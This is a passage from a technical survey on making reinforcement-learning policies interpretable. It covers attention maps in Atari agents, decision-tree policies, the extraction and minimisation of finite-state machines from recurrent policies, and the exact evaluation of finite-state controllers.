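with both sums over all cells. With only three cells scoring 5, 1 and 1, the weights would be 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the answer would consist almost entirely of the first cell's value. A query can ask for content, such as an enemy anywhere on the screen, or for a position, such as whatever is just ahead of the player's car.

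The maps showed some recognisable strategies. In Ms. Pacman, the agent attended to possible paths ahead of the player. In Space Invaders, it attended to spots beside the ship and dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. Mott and colleagues also inserted a fish into the video of Seaquest at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the picture, so it did not disappear, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is better evidence than a map alone because the intervention changed both the attention and the action.

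The table gives some of their 2019 Atari scores, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

| | Memoryless network | LSTM without attention | Attention agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 57 games | 284.5% | 45.0% | 407.1% |
| Mean of 57 games | 1,479.5% | 1,222.0% | 1,649.0% |
| Amidar | 50.9% | 2.7% | 1,138.9% |
| Breakout | 2,963.5% | 2,917.4% | 2,284.2% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 216.2% | 2.1% |
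| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 8,622.1% | 12.3% |

The attention agent's median score rose considerably, but it lost almost its entire score in Battle Zone and Chopper Command. The comparison with the LSTM is also weak evidence, because the LSTM scored 0.3% on Alien, where the memoryless network reached 272%. A gap that large looks more like failed training than a limit of recurrent memory.

### What an attention map leaves out

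Danesh and colleagues object that an explanation based on the attention map ignores how the agent computes its attention weights from the image and its memory. Suppose a light shows which of two doors is safe, then goes out. The agent's memory produces a query for the left door, the map highlights that door, and the agent walks through it. A viewer would naturally conclude that something about the door attracted the agent, when the reason was the light.

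The details of Mott and colleagues' design strengthen this objection. The LSTM receives the queries as well as the answers, so remembered information can reach the next decision without passing through the image. The visual part of the agent is recurrent too, so a highlighted cell may contain traces of earlier frames. And the map does not explain the memory-driven queries, which determine where the agent looks and account for much of its performance. When Mott and colleagues replaced them with fixed queries, the median score on seven games fell from 541% to 275%, although Seaquest improved.

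Mott and colleagues had already answered part of the objection with a test on four games. They set every attention weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest, and reran the agent. Performance did not degrade, so the agent was getting little information through its answers from the dim parts of the map. But the agent still computed the weights from the whole image and its memory before the small ones were removed, so the test does not show why it looked where it did. They acknowledged that the maps may be an incomplete explanation. A more direct test would keep the image fixed, swap in the memory from another episode, and check whether the map and the action change.

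Even a strongly highlighted object may have no part in the agent's strategy. Danesh and colleagues converted Atari policies into finite-state machines and found that the machines could play without using the screen and score no lower.

### Later attention designs

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added an attention module to a standard memoryless network and trained it on six games. The modified network scored 624 on Breakout, against 618 for the original; 6,634 on Beam Rider, against 6,949; and 5,421 on Ms. Pacman, against 4,874. A second design gave sharper saliency maps but lower scores.

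One of their variants may explain part of this loss. It merged all the cells into one weighted sum, like Mott and colleagues' agent but without its position codes, and its score on Beam Rider fell to 3,356. Without this merging, the later layers have separate weights for every cell and can amplify one that received little attention, so the map is a less reliable guide to what the agent uses. Nikulin and colleagues also compared their maps with recorded eye movements of human players and found a better match than chance. This match makes the maps look plausible, but an agent can attend to the same places as people and use the information differently.

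Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, worked on a different defect, which is that an object's highlight can appear beside it on the screen. This happens because the windows in a standard convolutional network overlap, so one object can show up in several cells. In Mott and colleagues' agent, for example, each cell covers about 20 × 20 pixels before the recurrent layer, but neighbouring cells are only 8 pixels apart. Pham and Cangelosi computed the map from windows that do not overlap and put ordinary convolutional layers after it.

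Pham and Cangelosi report two summary scores for their agent on 57 Atari games, 944% and 157%, against 922% and 140% without attention. (They label the larger figure the median and the smaller one the mean, which is probably the wrong way round.) Their agent did somewhat better than Mott and colleagues' on the six games where they compared the two. They also found the older agent's maps hard to understand in several games, including Boxing, where that agent had scored 744%. An agent can therefore play very well even when its built-in map is hard to understand. However, Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps by eye, and even a map that locates objects precisely doesn't show what the agent remembered.

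### The price of interpretability as a curve

A single comparison, such as 407% against 284%, gives only one point. The price of interpretability depends on how complex a policy the reader will accept. Let J(c) be the highest return of any readable policy with complexity at most c, and let J₀ be the return of the original network. Then

price(c) = J₀ − J(c)

The price can never rise with c, because a larger budget still allows all the smaller policies.

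In a T-maze with four arms at the junction instead of two, and a cue that points to each arm equally often, a finite-state controller with n memory nodes can distinguish at most n cues. Its best average return is therefore 0.25 with one node, 0.5 with two, 0.75 with three and 1.0 with four. The gap in return between this controller and a recurrent policy that always remembers the cue shrinks from 0.75 with one node to 0 with four, so a fifth node doesn't improve the return.

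Researchers can rarely calculate J(c), so they plot the best policies they managed to train. If training misses a good readable policy, they overestimate the performance lost by requiring readability. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) point out in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that good interpretable policies for chess or Go may exist even though no one has found them. Researchers underestimate the loss if they train the neural network badly.

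### Measuring complexity without people

Drawing the curve also requires a measure of complexity that works for different kinds of policy. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) started from Lipton's idea that a person should be able to work through a model. They used the time a computer needs per decision as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. A decision tree can be large but quick to run, since each decision follows a single path and skips every other branch.

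They took trained neural networks and fitted about 40,000 simpler policies to imitate them. These were linear rules, decision trees, *oblique* trees (which test a weighted sum of inputs at each node) and small neural networks. They then "unfolded" every policy into plain Python, with each operation written out in sequence. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, one unfolded linear policy computes three scores from the position x and the velocity v:

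- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. At the same position with v = −0.02, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. With a few such calculations, a person can see that near this position the policy pushes in the direction the car is already moving.

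Unfolding matters because ordinary software masks differences in complexity between policies. Before unfolding, policies of the same class had almost the same measured complexity even when their numbers of parameters were very different. After unfolding, trees took less time per decision than neural networks, but a neural network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

The class with the best balance of return and simplicity also differed between tasks. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, it was a neural network. In Pong it was a tree, and policies had to be fairly simple to solve the game. This held for both measures. In Seaquest, none of the simpler policies reached the score needed to solve the game. The Atari policies received a list of object properties instead of pixels, with 20 numbers for Pong and 180 for Seaquest. The length of this list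 was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be. Because all the policies imitated trained networks, these results also depend on how well the imitation worked.

### Trees for continuous control

Decision trees are the most common form of readable policy, accounting for 27 of the 88 works on readable policies and surrogates that Saulières counts. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains trees directly from reward, for tasks where an action is a number such as engine thrust. Each internal node compares one input with a threshold, and each leaf is a small linear formula. In one of the paper's trees for Lunar Lander, if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, the main engine's thrust is 2.1 × (tilt angle) + 0.2.

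A yes-or-no test gives no useful gradient, since a small change in the threshold usually doesn't change the result. During training, the tree therefore acts on yes-or-no decisions, but its gradients are computed as if those decisions were gradual. An older method trains a tree with gradual decisions and converts them to yes-or-no tests afterwards. In Lunar Lander, this conversion reduced the return from 226 to −452.

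Paleja and colleagues varied how many inputs, called *active features*, each leaf's formula could use. In Lunar Lander, the trees have 8 leaves, and a return above 200 counts as a successful landing. In Figure-8, the agent drives one car on a track that crosses itself and tries to keep traffic flowing.

| Active features per leaf | Parameters (Lunar Lander) | Return, Lunar Lander | Price, Lunar Lander | Return, Figure-8 |
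|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 190.1 | 108.4 | 1,072 |
| 2 | 101 | 258.4 | 40.1 | 1,089 |
| 3 | 133 | 275.8 | 22.7 | 1,049 |
| all | 165 | 300.5 | −2.0 | 994 |
| large neural network | 68,610 | 298.5 | 0 | 1,104 |

In Lunar Lander, adding the second feature recovers more than half of the lost return, and using the full formulas recovers all of it. In Figure-8, extra features bring no such gain, and the tree with all of them has the lowest return in the table.

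The size of a reported advantage also depends on which networks are used for comparison. Paleja and colleagues report that their trees outperformed neural networks by 33% in a multi-lane driving task. That figure matches the average over three networks of different sizes, one of which did very badly. Against the best of the three, the advantage is about 3%.

The way a tree is trained can matter as much as its form. In Lunar Lander, a tree with 256 leaves that imitated recorded actions of the large network scored −285.5. A tree with 32 leaves scored 184.7 when its training data also included states that the tree itself had reached, labelled by the network. Someone who tried only the first method would have concluded that such trees can't land the spacecraft.

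### A theorem about mazes

Mansour and colleagues proved that, in one kind of task, a policy can be put in readable form without losing any return. Their mazes have k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions, and the agent knows its coordinates and must take the shortest path to a goal. Every such maze has an optimal policy that is a decision tree with a linear test at each node and depth O(log k + 2ᵈ). In two or three dimensions, the depth therefore grows at most logarithmically with the number of obstacles.

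In two dimensions, the proof extends the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds one horizontal and one vertical line through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles. There is always a shortest path that goes from the agent's position to a corner of the agent's rectangle, then from corner to corner to the goal. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, then compares the total distance to the goal through each of the four corners.

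With 100 obstacles, there are at most 201 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle takes about 16 tests and choosing a corner takes 3 more, so a person could work out a decision by hand in a few minutes. But the lines can form more than 40,000 rectangles, and the tree needs branches for all of them. By Kohler and colleagues' two measures, the tree would do well on time per decision and badly on size. They make a related criticism of the maze result, which is that it assumes a tree is interpretable.

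### What these measures miss about memory

Kohler and colleagues, Paleja and colleagues, and Mansour and colleagues all studied memoryless policies. They measured the cost of making the rule from observation to action readable, but not of making a memory readable. If the agent in a maze could see only the neighbouring squares, many places would look the same and the theorem would no longer apply.

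Memory also changes what the proxies measure. A reader can work out what a memoryless policy does at step 80 from the observation at that step. For a recurrent policy, the reader also needs the hidden state, and has to replay the 79 earlier steps if it wasn't recorded. The GRU with 32 hidden entries in the previous section needs about 3,500 multiplications per step. At ten seconds each, one step would take a person almost ten hours. Kohler and colleagues added up the decision time over whole episodes and found that it did not change their conclusions, but none of their policies had memory.

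Size is a reasonable proxy for how easy a policy is to understand when the policies being compared have the same form and their inputs have names. Earlier user studies found that people judge models of the same class differently depending on size, and that they find decision trees easier to understand than equations. Kohler and colleagues' measure of time reproduces the second result, but they checked their measures against those earlier findings and did not ask people to read the new policies. In a study by Paleja and colleagues, 34 participants rated the trees as easier to work through and more interpretable than neural networks. These ratings are opinions, and asking people to predict the agent's next action would test their understanding more directly.

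An agent's size is a poor measure of how hard its hidden state is to explain. Mixing the 12 labelled scores of the RingWorld filter from the previous section would hide which position the agent's memory favours, without changing its behaviour. If both versions used full matrices, the two agents would also have about the same size and take about as long per decision. A measure that gives them the same score leaves out most of what makes a recurrent policy hard to explain.

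## Extracting a finite-state machine from a trained recurrent policy

The hidden state of a recurrent policy for the T-maze can take infinitely many values, but only a few differences between those values affect what the agent does. If a researcher can find these differences, they can group interchangeable hidden states, label each group, and draw the policy's memory as a diagram with a few states.

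Researchers tried extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks trained on language tasks long before deep reinforcement learning. In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues trained networks to recognise simple artificial languages, grouped the recorded hidden states into clusters, and made each cluster one state of a machine. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) describes these attempts as highly successful. It also cites a 1996 proof by Casey that if a network robustly learns such a language, its hidden states must be organised to correspond to the finite-state machine for that language.

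Koul and colleagues extended the idea to policies. They aimed to extract a *Moore machine*, a finite-state machine in which each state has one output, here an action. A Moore machine for the T-maze needs four states: "walk on, cue was left", "walk on, cue was right", "turn left" and "turn right". They expected the continuous memory in many policies to encode just a few discrete facts like these.

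### Turning vectors into symbols

The method starts from an ordinary trained policy. For Atari, Koul and colleagues used a network that extracts features from each 80 × 80 grey-scale frame and keeps its memory in a GRU with 32 hidden units. They ran this policy and recorded the features f and the hidden state h at every step. In each Atari episode, they let the policy play normally for a random number of steps, then made each later action random with 30% probability to cover more situations.

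On these recordings they trained two *quantized bottleneck networks*, one for features and one for hidden states. Each is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a middle layer. Here the middle layer can hold only the values −1, 0 and 1:

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x)))

The encoder E maps the input x to B numbers between −1 and 1, quantize rounds each to the nearest allowed value, and the decoder D rebuilds an approximation of x. For example, with B = 4, if the encoder maps two hidden states to (0.81, −0.12, −0.66, 0.30) and (0.93, 0.07, −0.58, 0.41), both get the code (1, 0, −1, 0), and the network can't distinguish them from then on.

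With an ordinary tanh output, the value 0 is hard to learn because tanh is steep around zero. Koul and colleagues therefore used

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

which has a slope of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 at x = 0. An input of 0.3 gives 0.08, where tanh gives 0.29. All inputs between about −0.80 and 0.80 round to 0, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh.

Rounding also blocks the gradient. If an encoder output rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the rounded value stays at 1. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the encoder would never learn. Koul and colleagues used a *straight-through estimator*, which rounds in the forward pass but treats the derivative of rounding as 1 in the backward pass. If a decoder input below 1 would reduce the loss, training lowers the encoder output from 0.60. This gradient is approximate, but it trained the bottlenecks well.

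The next step is to insert both bottlenecks into the policy. The feature bottleneck goes between the feature extractor and the GRU, and the other goes on the loop that carries the hidden state to the next time step:

h′ = δ(b_f(f), b_h(h))

The bottlenecks reconstruct their inputs with slight errors, which can change the policy's actions, and errors in the hidden state carry over into later steps. Where this lowered the score, Koul and colleagues fine-tuned the modified network on the original recordings until it matched the original network's action probabilities. Matching the probabilities was much more stable than matching only the chosen actions, perhaps because a target of 0.51 and 0.49 preserves how close the choice was. They had also tried to train networks with discrete memory from scratch, but none of these played Atari well.

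Finally, they ran the modified network and recorded each state code, the feature code that followed, the next state code and the action. If the recording contains p different state codes and q different feature codes, the machine is a table with p rows and q columns. Each cell names the next state, or stays blank if that combination did not occur in the recording. A bottleneck of B units allows 3ᴮ codes, but *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that a policy may not reach all of them. With B = 64 there are about 3 × 10³⁰ possible codes, of which one Pong policy used 380.

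This raw machine is usually larger than necessary. Koul and colleagues shrank it with a method that Paull and Unger published in 1959 for machines whose transition tables have blank cells. Two states can merge if they carry the same action and if, for every symbol, they lead to states that can also merge. A blank cell is compatible with any entry. Koul and colleagues also merged symbols that have the same effect in every state.

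### Tests with known answers

To check whether the procedure finds the right machine, Koul and colleagues built Mode Counter, an environment for which they knew the smallest correct machine. The environment is always in one of four modes, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the current mode at every step of the episode. The agent sees only a number between 0 and 1, which is random when it doesn't indicate the mode. In the version called Amnesia, the number always indicates the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind it never does, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker the number indicates the mode only when a new mode begins, so the agent has to remember the mode and count how long it has lasted.

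They tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes on each version.

| Environment | States before minimising | States after | Symbols after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6–7 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Blind | 12–13 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| Tracker, three settings | 23–91 | 10 | 4 | 100% |
| Tracker, smallest bottlenecks | 58 | 50 | 4 | 98% |

(One Blind entry lists 5 states before minimising and 10 after, which must be a misprint, so the table omits the 5.) In 11 of the 12 cases, the result is the smallest correct machine, and its structure shows how the policy uses memory. The Blind machine has a single symbol, so its transitions can't depend on what the agent sees. In the Amnesia machine, the next state depends only on the current symbol, so the past has no influence. In the one failure, accuracy was perfect with either bottleneck alone and fell only when the errors from both were combined.

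The Tomita grammars, a standard test for extraction methods, are seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. The agent reads a string one symbol at a time and must decide at the end whether the grammar accepts it. The method recovered the known machines for five of the grammars with bottlenecks of both 8 and 16 units. Grammar 5 accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. With 16 units, the network used 316 different codes, and minimisation reduced them to the correct four states, one for each combination of odd and even counts. With 8 units, the accuracy was 96% and the minimal machine had 115 states. Grammar 6 accepts strings in which the difference between the numbers of 1s and 0s is divisible by three. Three states are enough for this grammar, but the extracted machines had 11 or 12. The original network was itself only 99% accurate on it.

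In these tests, when error rates were 1% to 4%, the extracted machines were roughly 4 to 29 times larger than necessary. A large extracted machine is therefore weak evidence of a complicated policy, since a slightly inaccurate bottleneck or network can also make the machine large.

### The price in six Atari games

Nobody knew in advance what the machines for Atari policies would look like. The table gives the range over four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

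| Game | Original score | Just after insertion | After fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
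| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Extracting a finite-state machine did not lower the score in Pong, Freeway or Bowling, and lowered it by at most 3 points in Boxing. The loss was 350 to 396 points in Breakout, about half the original score, and 390 to 780 points in Space Invaders. Minimising the machine didn't lower the score in any of these games, so the bottlenecks caused the whole loss. Larger bottlenecks did not reliably help. The smallest pair gave the best score in Breakout and the largest gave the best in Space Invaders, though with one result per setting such differences may be chance.

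Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare situations that the bottlenecks reconstructed badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The original network did this, but the discretised one did not and ran out of time. An autoencoder is trained to minimise its average error, so a situation that takes up one frame in 2,000 has only 0.05% of the weight in that average, however much of the score depends on it. Random actions in the recording may not help here, since an agent that plays 30% of its moves at random is less likely to clear a board.

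An unchanged score after extraction can also mean that the original policy was simple. The machine extracted for Freeway has one state and always moves up. It matches the original policy's score of 21, but that policy was mediocre, since Koul and colleagues list 30.3 for an earlier memoryless agent on the same game.

The Pong machine looks more informative. Each of its symbols leads to the same state from everywhere, as in Amnesia, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. That is odd, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The explanation probably lies in their choice of deterministic games, in which the same actions always produce the same frames. Imagine a game that cycles through four frames, and a policy that responds with left, left, right, right:

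| State | Action | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | – | B | – | – |
| B | left | – | – | C | – |
| C | right | – | – | – | D |
| D | right | A | – | – | – |

A and B have the same action and no column in which both have an entry, so they can merge, and so can C and D. The resulting machine has two states. Frames 1 and 2 always lead to "left" and frames 3 and 4 always lead to "right", so it looks like a policy that reacts to the screen without memory. The original table fits that policy and one that repeats four actions from memory without using the screen equally well. The Pong machine that shrank to 3 states started with 373 states and 372 symbols, so its table was probably almost as empty as this one.

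The evidence from Bowling is stronger, because the bottleneck gave every frame the same code before minimisation and the network still scored 60. The network must therefore have been playing a fixed sequence of actions. In the extracted machine, this sequence is an opening followed by a loop. Koul and colleagues note that this is hard to see from watching the game.

### What minimising hides

Danesh and colleagues, including Koul and Fern, later argued that minimal machines are a bad starting point for understanding a policy in detail. Minimisation merges states whenever the logic allows it, even if a person would see nothing in common between the situations. In their minimal machine for Ms. Pacman, it is hard to say what one state represents, because it branches on frames from the start of the game, from the middle with no ghost near, from the middle with a ghost very close, and from the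 end with few rewards left.

Minimising can also make a policy look more dependent on the screen than it is. A *decision point* is a state whose successor depends on the observation. One of their Boxing machines had 1,097 states and no decision points, so it was a single long sequence. Its minimal form had 14 states, all of them decision points. The same thing happens in the four-frame example, where each original state has one successor, but after merging, the frame determines whether the machine stays in "left" or moves to "right".

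Danesh and colleagues therefore kept the large machine and simplified only its diagram. They replaced every unbranched run of states with one arrow labelled with its length. They unrolled loops that the policy goes through only once per visit, because these look like decisions but are not. Where several symbols lead from one state to the same next state, they drew one arrow labelled with the number of symbols. They also collapsed the stretches when the agent's actions have no effect, at the beginning and end of a game. In Pong, these changes reduced a diagram of 384 states to one with a single decision point, which the game reaches once per round and which leads into one of three loops.

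To find out what the policy looks at there, they used *differential attention*. It compares two observations, o₁ and o₂, that send the machine down different branches:

1. Find the units of the feature bottleneck whose codes differ between o₁ and o₂.
2. For each such unit, take its value f before rounding and use *integrated gradients*, a method that assigns each pixel a share of the change in f between the two images. The shares satisfy Σᵢ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂).
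3. Average the size of the shares over all these units to get one map.

For example, if a unit has the value 0.9 for one frame and −0.7 for the other, the pixels' shares add up to 1.6. This map shows which pixels separate one branch from another, unlike an ordinary saliency map, which shows what affects the action in one frame.

In Pong, the two frames were almost identical. The map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, and the ball's position differed very slightly between the frames. The game starts the ball in a different position in even and odd rounds, and the policy had learned to branch on that difference, though doing so didn't seem to have any strategic value.

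### Policies that still score without the screen

Danesh and colleagues tested whether a branch matters to the score by removing it, a method they call *functional pruning*. At each decision point, they cut the least used branch, sent the machine down the most used branch instead, and played the game again. If the score dropped by more than a set tolerance, they restored the branch; otherwise they left it out and tried the next. The pruned machine may act differently from the original, because the aim is to test whether the observation was needed at all.

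The table shows the results for the larger of the two pairs of bottlenecks they tested.

| Game | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before pruning | Score after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pacman | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
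| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |

Removing every branch that depended on an observation did not lower the score of any of the seven policies. Weak training can't fully explain this, because the same happened with agents trained by R2D2, a different algorithm that reached far higher scores in some games, such as 52,000 in Space Invaders and 390,000 in Seaquest.

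In a deterministic game, an agent can reproduce any score it has reached by repeating the same fixed sequence of actions. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the networks didn't have to learn such a sequence, and most of the networks' actions did depend on the screen. The pruning result shows what is needed to reach the score, but the unpruned Pong policy did respond to the ball's position. Determinism also explains how one study could find that Pong needs no memory while the next found that it needs no observations. When every episode unfolds the same way, the frame and the time step carry the same information, so either is enough to choose the action.

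Deterministic Atari is therefore a poor test of how much performance a policy loses when its memory is made readable. A finite-state machine can match the original policy's score there by replaying a recorded sequence of actions, without containing anything a person would call a strategy. In Ms. Pacman, the policy took most branches only once and never used any transition more than four times in an episode, so it was hardly generalising.

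### Random starts and the LunarLander machine

Danesh and colleagues also studied three control tasks with some randomness, and observations mattered in these. In CartPole, the pruned machine alternates between a state that pushes the cart left and one that pushes it right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity becomes positive, and switches back depending on both the pole's velocity and its angle. It scores 500, the same as before pruning. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-link arm up to a given height, the machine applies torque in one direction until the lower link stops rising, then reverses it to add to the pull of gravity. People can understand both machines' behavior in terms of the task.

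LunarLander is much harder to simplify. The table compares the three tasks at two bottleneck sizes each. The number of cells is the number of states times the number of symbols.

| Task | States | Cells in the table | Score | Score after pruning | Minimal states | Score of minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 126 | 500 | 500 | 3 | 500 |
| CartPole | 8 | 464 | 500 | 500 | 3 | 500 |
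| Acrobot | 12 | 456 | −77.1 | −80.7 | 3 | −80 |
| Acrobot | 42 | 8,400 | −77.1 | −79.9 | 3 | −86 |
| LunarLander | 1,426 | 1.6 million | 180.4 | 172.2 | 41 | 165 |
| LunarLander | 1,389 | 2.0 million | 204.9 | 197.3 | 19 | 147 |

Minimising the last machine from 1,389 states to 19 lowers its score by 58 points, from just above 200, the usual threshold for a successful landing, to well below it. Minimisation is supposed to produce an equivalent machine, so the score shouldn't change.

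Danesh and colleagues do not explain the drop, but blank cells are a likely cause. A recording of 100 episodes with 300 steps each could fill at most 1.5% of two million cells, and the minimal machine is equivalent to the original only on the filled cells. Suppose states A, B and C all fire the left engine. In the recording, symbol x leads from A to a state that fires the main engine and from C to a state that does nothing, but x never occurs in B. The method can merge B with either A or C. If it merges B with A, the new machine will fire the main engine when x follows B in a new episode, whatever the original network would have done.

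*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Compatibility between states in these machines is not always transitive. In the paper's example, A is compatible with B and B with C, but A is not compatible with C. A procedure that merges all states connected by compatible pairs would therefore merge A and C, which must stay separate.

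Neither problem appears in deterministic games, because each new episode repeats the recorded transitions and never reaches a blank cell. This fits the results, in which minimising the machine did not lower scores in Atari or CartPole, lowered them slightly in Acrobot and lowered them most in LunarLander. The drop grew roughly with the size of the table. But the results cover only six machines, and the small differences may be noise, since there is no measure of how much scores vary between episodes.

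Randomness also makes the machine harder to read. Pruning left 230 of the 249 decision points in the larger-table LunarLander machine. Danesh and colleagues could describe individual points. The first, for example, depends on the lander's velocities but not its position, and fires the engine that steadies it. But they found it difficult to describe the whole policy concisely. When they tried Atari games with added randomness, the machines were even harder to read. Different episodes passed through mostly different states, so more recording mainly added more states.

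They suggest two possible reasons. The bottlenecks may be splitting situations that the policy treats alike, which a better method could fix. Or the policy may consist of many memorised action sequences, with each new situation triggering the most similar one. In that case, no extraction method would find a small machine that does the same thing, and the policy would have to be trained differently.

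### Later extraction methods

Much of the later work concerns deciding which hidden states or histories count as the same. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large or infinite sets of inputs, such as vectors of decimals, by learning a type of machine that accepts them. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) works in the opposite direction from minimisation. In its grid example, the algorithm starts with one state and adds others when counterexamples reveal paths it has not covered. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts controllers either by grouping nearby hidden states or by gradually pushing a network towards deterministic transitions. It warns that a proof about the extracted controller applies to the neural one only under additional conditions.

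Li and colleagues asked how much memory a machine needs. In one of their tasks, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, then waits. It behaves the same way during the wait in all four cases, but it needs two bits of memory then, one after the grasp and none after the placement. When they attached a quantized readout to a GRU but left its hidden state continuous, the readout registered only 1.06 of the required two bits, and the hidden state carried the rest. Koul and colleagues' design avoids this error because the codes sit on the memory loop itself, so the hidden state can't carry information past them. Even then, a robot may store a cue in the position of its arm, which an analysis of the network's memory would miss.

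Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) propose the most direct successor in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They object that, in the earlier method, the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of bottleneck units, the machine can't change its memory at random, and the straight-through gradient is biased. They instead train a separate network to imitate the policy from recorded observations and actions. Its memory layer has one unit for each of N memory nodes, where the user chooses N. During training, a *Gumbel softmax* layer puts almost all the weight on one node while still letting gradients through. Afterwards, they run the network once for every combination of node and observation and record the output, so the finished controller has no blank cells. The entries for combinations that never occurred in training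 are still guesses, but they come from the trained network rather than from whichever states were convenient to merge.

Extracted controllers with three nodes performed only slightly worse than the recurrent policy on most of the test problems. On a network-control problem, the recurrent policy averaged −12.56 and the extracted controller −12.71. The figures were 1.00 and 0.99 on an interception task, and 0.61 and 0.58 on a drone task. These controllers can also replace the neural policy in formal verification. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) had already adapted quantized bottlenecks for this use.

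The node counts of Hudák and colleagues' controllers are not comparable with the state count of the Pong machine. A Moore machine needs at least one state for every action it uses, while their controllers choose the action from the node and the observation together. In their form, the Pong machine would need only one node. The complexity moves into a table with an entry for each pair of node and observation. One of their problems has about 158,000 observations, so a three-node controller for it has about 474,000 entries. Its memory is small enough for a person to read, but its policy is too large.

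Extraction also lost more performance on harder problems, where one policy had to handle many variants of an environment. On one of these, an avoidance task, the gap between the recurrent policy and the extracted controller widened as the recurrent policy improved. Hudák and colleagues then trained the same imitating network without the discrete layer, so that it could use continuous memory, and it matched the original policy. The loss therefore came from the limit on memory rather than from the imitation.

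## Extracted controllers whose performance can be computed exactly

Anyone with a complete model of the environment can calculate a finite-state controller's expected return exactly, which is useful even if nobody reads the controller. For a recurrent policy, they can usually only estimate the expected return by averaging over many episodes, which can miss rare failures. If a policy crashes a drone once in 10,000 flights, a test of 2,000 flights has an 82% chance of showing no crash.

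### Combining a controller with its environment

Hudák and colleagues define a finite-state controller by a set of memory nodes, a starting node n₀ and two rules:

- α(a | n, z) is the probability of taking action a in node n after observation z.
- η(n′ | n, z) is the probability that the next node is n′.

The environment moves from state s to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a) and pays a reward R(s, a), and each state s produces one observation z. The pair (s, n) therefore fixes the probabilities of everything that follows. These pairs form a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities and leaves no choices open. It moves from one pair to the next with probability

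P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ α(a | n, z) T(s′ | s, a)

and the value of a pair, meaning the expected reward from there on, satisfies

V(s, n) = Σₐ α(a | n, z) R(s, a) + Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) V(s′, n′)

where the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, n′). This gives one linear equation for each pair. The value of the controller is V(s₀, n₀), where s₀ is the environment's starting state. There is no discount factor, because these tasks run until the agent reaches a target.

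Take a T-maze with a single corridor cell, where each step forward succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Suppose a two-node controller has a slightly faulty memory. At every step in the corridor, it keeps its node with probability 0.9 and switches to the other with probability 0.1. If the cue was "left", the agent earns 1 when it reaches the junction in node L and 0 when it reaches it in node R. Let x be the value of standing in the corridor in node L, and y the value of standing there in node R:

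- x = 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) + 0.5 × (0.9x + 0.1y)
- y = 0.5 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) + 0.5 × (0.1x + 0.9y)

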